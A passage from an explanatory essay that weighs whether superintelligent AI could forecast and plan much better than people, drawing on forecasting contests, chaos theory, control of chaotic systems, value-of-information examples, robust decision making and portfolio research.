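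Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. ForecastBench has questions up to ten years ahead, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, but the longest can't resolve until the 2030s. Results from human forecasters suggest that more skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Nobody has yet had time to test whether today's AI systems would rank as high on forecasts several years ahead.

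Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if they took a certain action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that the systems still trailed top superforecasters. A government choosing between two policies therefore can't assume that a bot that wins forecasting contests will be as good at predicting what each policy would do.

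### The dispute over headroom

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that geopolitical forecasting has a high irreducible error and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They therefore expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

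*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the claims about forecasting and persuasion in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay among the predictions that have been falsified or soon will be. This is premature for forecasting. A tie with a team of professionals matches what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, and the Metaculus Cup winners beat individuals rather than teams. The prediction will fail if bots clearly outperform such teams.

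Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to the essay in September 2025. The guide warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and urged them to prepare for effects of AI that nobody can foresee. That warning is about predicting AI's effects on society, and it doesn't revise the claim about elections.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed more generally what limits results when intelligence is plentiful. He listed five factors: the slow pace of experiments and other physical events, missing data, intrinsic complexity, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. On complexity, he wrote that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. But he expected AI to find ways around many of the other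 limits over time.

Amodei didn't say how much of politics is unpredictable in this way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he worried that a state could use powerful AI as a "virtual Bismarck", a strategist that would greatly improve its diplomacy and military planning. That worry makes sense only if better judgement can still bring large gains in politics. But those gains need not come from better forecasts, since a strategist could also, for example, think of better plans.

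Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting has little room left to improve, based on a study he co-wrote in 2010. In that study, prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for American football games, and 6% less for films' box-office takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable by evening out the teams with salary caps and drafts. The markets' Brier score for sport was only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, whereas the professionals' score on Metaculus questions was 0.13 better. Reeves and his co-authors had partly anticipated this reply. Even in games between a winning team and a losing one, they found that the best market's error was only about 4% smaller than that of a model based on past wins and losses.

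Alexander puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people at about 70%. He used analogies to estimate the possible gain. Suppose a market dominated by excellent forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. If AI improves on the market by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would give the event a 54% chance on average. If top forecasters are as far from perfect as top chess players were, it would give 62%. Alexander admits that the calculations are rough, and the analogies give no reason to expect politics to resemble chess.

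Two results are more direct evidence that market prices can be improved on. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, on the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had resolved by August 2026. A founder of Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is one of the best returns in Kalshi's history, so luck and selection may explain part of it, and a bot can also profit by trading faster than others. These results show that forecasts can be more accurate than the market's, but not that they can be more accurate than those of the best forecasters.

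Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes weaknesses in forecasting bots that developers could probably fix. Some bots can't open web pages that people can read, and some misapply the rules of probability. Fixing these weaknesses would improve the bots, but might only raise them to a ceiling that the best human forecasters have already reached.

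### What would reveal a ceiling

If the professionals' Brier score is 0.12, the lowest possible score with the same public information might be 0.115 or 0.06. Bots that improve from 0.16 to 0.12 will match the professionals in either case, so the match doesn't show which is true. The lowest possible score is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the probability of an event given that information, but nobody can observe q for a single election.

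The trend in scores as models get stronger would be more informative. Near a ceiling, each new generation should gain less than the last, and very different systems should end up with almost the same score. In the spring contest, Metaculus compared eight models with versions set to reason more. All eight did better with more reasoning, and GPT-5.1's average score against the other Metaculus bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the chief executive of the start-up FutureSearch says that within a day of Claude Fable's release, the company found the model to be the best single agent on the company's own benchmark. More intelligence was therefore still helping. But the eight pairs in the spring contest were weaker than the best bots and professionals, so their results can't show whether the gains continue above that level.

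Two seasons are too few to tell whether the bot team's scores against the professionals have levelled off near zero or are rising steadily, and the change from −1.25 to −0.26 is well within chance. Human forecasters also use AI for research, so if better models help both teams equally, the gap will stay near zero even while both improve. A fixed human baseline like ForecastBench's avoids this problem, but it works only if the questions stay equally hard over the years.

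Pooling gives another clue. If a and b are two forecasts of the same event and y is the outcome, 1 or 0, then

((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − (a − b)²/4

When two forecasts differ, their average therefore has a smaller squared error than the mean of their separate squared errors. If two equally good teams differ by 20 percentage points on every question, averaging their forecasts gives a mean squared error 0.01 lower than either team's. Two forecasters who had both reached the ceiling with the same information would give the same probabilities, so averaging their forecasts would not reduce the error.

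In the spring contest, the best bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The gain suggests that single bots still made avoidable errors, although it may be partly noise. Much larger teams did worse because they included weak bots, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12. Pooling the best bots with the professionals would be a better test of whether forecasts are near a ceiling, because the two groups are about equally accurate and may make different mistakes. A lack of gain from pooling would be harder to interpret, because bots may agree as a result of sharing the same model's errors. Nine of the ten top bot makers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4.

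Part of the present error comes from missing information that later news supplies. Over 3,175 resolved questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.084 when ForecastBench froze them and 0.077 ten days later, so ten days of events and trading removed about 9% of the error. A superintelligence might have foreseen some of those events, but we can't tell from the prices how many.

Simulated worlds could show how close AI forecasters are to the ceiling in simple cases. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same saved position. If a city falls in 300 of 1,000 replays, its true chance of falling is close to 30%, and researchers can measure how far any forecast is from the best possible one. The institute aims to test conditional and causal forecasts, and forecasters may have more or less room to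 improve in real politics than in the game.

### Forecasts about AI

On at least one subject, AI progress, the best human forecasters have done much worse than was possible. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated its progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

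This is partly because good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly for the present case. That works when the process is stable, but it lags behind a rapidly growing quantity. Metaculus encourages the same habit in its own bots by telling them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

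The misses may also be less damning than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. If ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance, at least five will happen only about once in 16,000 tries. But if all ten depend on whether AI research speeds up, they could all happen 5% of the time. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts accept this explanation and expect forecasts to be more accurate in future. Others think extending trends works better than using base rates for forecasting AI.

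Extending trends has worked less well outside technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of the predictions about politics and culture did not. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, which would make its future harder to predict with the methods that have worked so far.

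## Acting well without predicting well

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C all winter without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Poor forecasts don't always lead to poor decisions, so a superintelligence that couldn't predict the world wouldn't necessarily decide badly.

### Does unpredictability limit skill?

Heninger and Johnson wrote in *The Power of Intelligence*, the opening part of their 2023 post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, that a superintelligence might barely outdo people at a task either because people already do it almost perfectly or because nobody can do it well. They argued that chaos makes some tasks too hard for anyone, because planning depends on prediction. Their AI Impacts page *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives noughts and crosses as a task that is too easy and pinball as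 one that is too hard. It also dismisses stories in which an AI slightly changes one person's tone of voice to start a long chain of events that ends in human extinction, because chaos would make some link in the chain unpredictable and no intelligence could plan it.

Critics mostly accepted Heninger's physics but not the conclusion that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Expert players do play consistently well, by keeping the ball out of the chaotic regions, where by Heninger's calculation nobody could predict more than 12 bounces. One commenter on the post wrote that intelligence is about steering events towards intended outcomes rather than passively predicting them. Another wrote that people with a trustworthy question-answering AI would ask it for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. A third objected that the post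 had merged two separate claims, since an AI that could imitate 10 trillion unusually clever people, each working at 100 times human speed, would far exceed humanity without being omniscient.

People build bridges and eradicate diseases in a chaotic world, so chaos can't rule out good planning altogether. To establish that a superintelligence could plan little better than people can, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. This doesn't follow from chaos theory, and if it were true, human science would also have little left to discover.

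Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, conceded much of this. They note that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system, make it irrelevant, or control which chaotic pattern occurs, and that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. They still claim that extra intelligence helps less where success depends on predicting chaotic events.

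In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman used diminishing returns to argue that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, because long-term strategy depends on events that nobody can foresee. As evidence they cited army test scores for Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. But AI Impacts points out that boards and voters also want qualities such as charisma, which could explain the pattern. The scores also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside it. Heninger and Johnson themselves thought it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

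### How much an agent has to predict

The critics can't do without prediction entirely. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent good at a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, n the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Someone who studies only the agent's choices can then work out P with an error of at most

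√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 51 steps. If an action has a 50% chance of working, an observer can estimate that chance from the agent's choices to within about 10 percentage points. For a result with a 1% chance, the margin of error is about 2 points, larger than the chance itself. An agent can therefore be this competent and still know almost nothing about how likely rare disasters are.

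The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and that the environment's rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption. Richens and colleagues also showed that an agent doesn't need a world model if it optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action.

But the agent needs to know only the odds of each next step, not the long-range forecasts that chaos prevents. A casino can't predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, yet it knows the odds and makes a steady profit. A model also doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect the agent's goals.

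### Steering a chaotic system

A controller that keeps making corrections needs to predict only as far as the next correction. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke used this fact to develop the OGY method, which controls chaotic systems with very small adjustments.

The chaotic rule 4x(1 − x) shows how it works. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays at 0.75 forever, but any small distance from 0.75 doubles at each step. Suppose a controller can slightly change the 4. If d is the distance of x above 0.75 and s is the amount the controller adds to the 4, then

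next distance ≈ −2d + 0.1875s

The controller can make this zero by choosing s = 10.7d. If x is 0.755, the next value without a nudge would be about 0.740, twice as far from 0.75. If the controller raises the 4 to about 4.053, the next value is 0.7498. By measuring and correcting at every step, the controller can hold x near 0.75 indefinitely, and the nudges soon become tiny.

With this method, a controller that can change the 4 by at most 0.053 has to wait until x comes within about 0.005 of 0.75. This happens in only about one step in 136, so the wait may last hundreds of steps. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) describes the same delay for a similar rule.

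Chaos lets this kind of control work with only small adjustments. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many unstable repeating patterns, and a controller can choose one and hold the system there. Small nudges would barely change a system that already had a stable cycle. In the first laboratory test, also in 1990, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano steadied the chaotic swaying of a magnetic ribbon by slightly adjusting a magnetic field. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft in orbit near a point that trails the Moon.

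One commenter on *The Power of Intelligence* called chaotic systems "steerable systems" because someone who knows their state and rules well enough can direct them with very little force. Others replied that this works only while the controller keeps acting on the system. If the controller in the example stops when x is a millionth away from 0.75, the distance grows to about 0.25 within 18 steps, and x varies irregularly again. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* adds that random noise can occasionally push a system far from its target even while control continues.

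Slow feedback is a bigger problem. Claussen and Schuster, in *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, considered a controller whose measurements are τ steps old. Simple feedback then works only if errors grow at each step by a factor of less than

1 + 1/τ

In the example, errors double, so the simple method fails with a delay of even one step. If an error in economic policy grew by 10% a year, a government that used this method with ten-year-old figures could not contain it.

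A controller can overcome the limit by calculating the system's current state from its old measurement and its record of recent nudges. But this works only if the system starts much closer to the target. In the example, each extra step of delay roughly doubles the wait before control can begin. The controller has to predict only as far ahead as its feedback is delayed, so a superintelligence with faster sensors could use shorter forecasts.

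AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) states more generally that a controller's corrections must be of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos magnifies, and must arrive before the errors grow too large. If chaos in the brain magnifies atomic events, complete control of a person would require atomic-scale corrections inside the head more than once a second. That would be a real limit, but manipulation requires much less. For example, a swindler only needs to get a victim to sign one document.

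### Short forecasts and repeated adjustment

Companies and governments can also correct their plans as news arrives, although large corrections are expensive. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It*, first drafted in 2018, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied how far ahead such planners need to predict. In each period of their model, a decision-maker chooses a level of activity, such as a factory's output, and loses more the further that level is from the ideal. Changing the level costs an amount proportional to the square of the change, so one jump of ten units costs ten times as much as ten steps of one unit. This favours long-range forecasts, which give the decision-maker time to change gradually.

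Millner and Heyen then gave the decider a fixed total of forecast accuracy to divide between the near and distant future. The best division put most of the accuracy into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when changing a decision was very costly. The decider can use near-term forecasts to correct earlier mistakes, because distant events eventually become near ones.

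The model is limited because it assumes that the decider's actions don't affect the conditions it has to adapt to, and that an error of a given size always does the same harm. A factory can recover from making too many chairs, but not from going bankrupt. Repeated adjustment also fails when there is only one chance to choose. In an article on the research, the American Economic Association gives the example of a farmer who can't change crops a couple of months after planting if the weather turns out bad.

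### Experiments and the value of information

A decider who can't predict the result of an action can sometimes try it on a small scale. Suppose the baker is considering a ten-year lease on a second shop. If people in the new district like the bread, the shop will make €100,000 over the ten years, and if not, it will lose €200,000. The baker thinks there is an 80% chance of success, so the lease is worth 0.8 × €100,000 − 0.2 × €200,000 = €40,000.

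The baker could first run a market stall in the district for a month. Suppose the stall's result is right 80% of the time, both when the shop would succeed and when it would fail. If the baker signs the lease only after a good result, there is a 64% chance of a successful shop and a 4% chance of a failing one, so the plan is worth €56,000 on average. The stall is worth up to €16,000, the gain over deciding without it, while a perfect test would be worth €40,000.

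An experiment has value only if some result would change the decision. If the stall's results were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing as a test, because the lease would still have a positive expected value after a bad month and the baker would sign it whatever the result.

Experiments can reveal what experts fail to foresee. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke described how, in 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested a small change to ad headlines on the search engine Bing. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer ran a quick test. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

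A superintelligence could design better experiments and learn more from each one. It couldn't make a ten-year trial finish sooner, but it might find an early sign that predicts the result. Some experiments are also too dangerous to run.

### Keeping options open

If a choice is irreversible, waiting for more information can be worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area.

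Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or wait a year to decide. Building now brings an extra €10 million in the first year. After that, the reservoir will be worth €100 million if the valley contains nothing special, or cost €80 million if it contains a plant that could have provided a valuable medicine. The two cases are equally likely, and biologists will know which is true within a year.

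| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never build | €0 |
| Build now | €10m + ½ × €100m − ½ × €80m = €20m |
| Wait, then build only if there is no such plant | ½ × €100m = €50m |

A government that compared only building now with never building would flood the valley and lose the chance to make a better decision later. Waiting is better even for a government that doesn't mind risk. The Environment Agency uses similar reasoning in its plan for protecting London from tidal floods. It is postponing the decision on how to replace the Thames Barrier, monitoring the sea level, and setting land aside for defences London may later need.

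In the example, waiting costs the €10 million from the first year, so it is worthwhile only if it brings useful information. If the biologists learned nothing, waiting would be worth just €10 million, and the government should build at once. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a rare species may die out while a government waits for better evidence before protecting it.

### Policies for many possible futures

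Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for decisions whose odds are in dispute. They describe it in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use a computer to simulate a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They then look for the conditions that make it fail, change the policy to deal with them, and repeat. The revised policy often includes warning signs for when to switch to another plan.

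The method searches for policies that do acceptably across as many futures as possible, whereas maxmin ranks policies only by their worst case. The method also shows decision-makers what they would give up to cover the remaining futures.

In 2015, Nidhi Kalra and colleagues used the method to help the water utility in Lima, Peru, plan for uncertain rainfall and demand. They tested combinations of the projects in the utility's long-term plan and found that the utility didn't need all of them to keep the water supply reliable. It could save about 25% of the investment cost, or more than $600 million, and postpone lower-priority projects until it knew more.

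The method takes a lot of computation, which would matter less to a superintelligence. Its results also depend on which futures the analysts include and what they count as acceptable. A policy that works acceptably in many futures may do worse in the most likely one than a policy designed for that future.

### Equal shares against optimized portfolios

Ignoring forecasts can sometimes work as well as optimizing. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods for choosing an investment portfolio with a simple rule that puts an equal share of the money into each asset. None of the 14 was consistently better across seven datasets, whether judged by return relative to risk or by how much trading it required.

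The optimized methods did poorly because they required too many estimates. With 50 assets, the standard method needs 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, which measure how pairs of assets move together. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, ten years of records leave its average uncertain by almost half a percentage point a month. That is enough to make a mediocre asset look excellent, so an optimizer puts too much money into assets that were lucky.

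DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that, in a market like the American one, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors usually use five or ten years of data. The estimates also assume that the market never changes. Gigerenzer, who co-wrote the 2017 article, often cites this result to show that simple rules can match complex ones under uncertainty.

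Later researchers disputed how far the result extends. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that the optimized portfolios did badly because their return estimates relied on short recent samples. With longer records or even crude but plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios usually beat equal shares. In 2011 Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou found that combining equal shares with an optimized portfolio was often better than using either alone. In 2012 Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek showed that simple methods that shift money towards less volatile assets could beat equal shares even after trading costs.

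The result is therefore a warning against trusting poor estimates, but it doesn't set a limit on intelligence. A superintelligence could choose equal shares when it had little useful data and depart from them when it knew more. Someone who always uses equal shares ignores even good information, so with 25 assets they would put 4% of their money into a company that is clearly about to collapse.

### Opponents who adapt

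All these methods become less reliable when someone works against the decider. A commenter on *The Power of Intelligence* pointed out that people inside a system can cancel an outsider's influence if they can observe and respond faster, even if they are much less intelligent. People inside the system can also make some choices at random, as Holmes could to evade Moriarty.

An opponent can also spoil an experiment. A fraudster may repay several small loans on time to persuade a bank to grant a large one. A company that waits in order to keep its options open may lose the site it wanted to a competitor. Robust policies are vulnerable to opponents too. A security plan that fails in only 10 of 1,000 simulated futures may protect well against accidents, but an attacker who knows the plan will try to bring about one of those ten.

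A superintelligence could usually respond faster than human opponents, and it might notice the fraudster's pattern or find the ten weak points before the attacker did. It would have no such advantage over another superintelligence that was equally fast and well informed.
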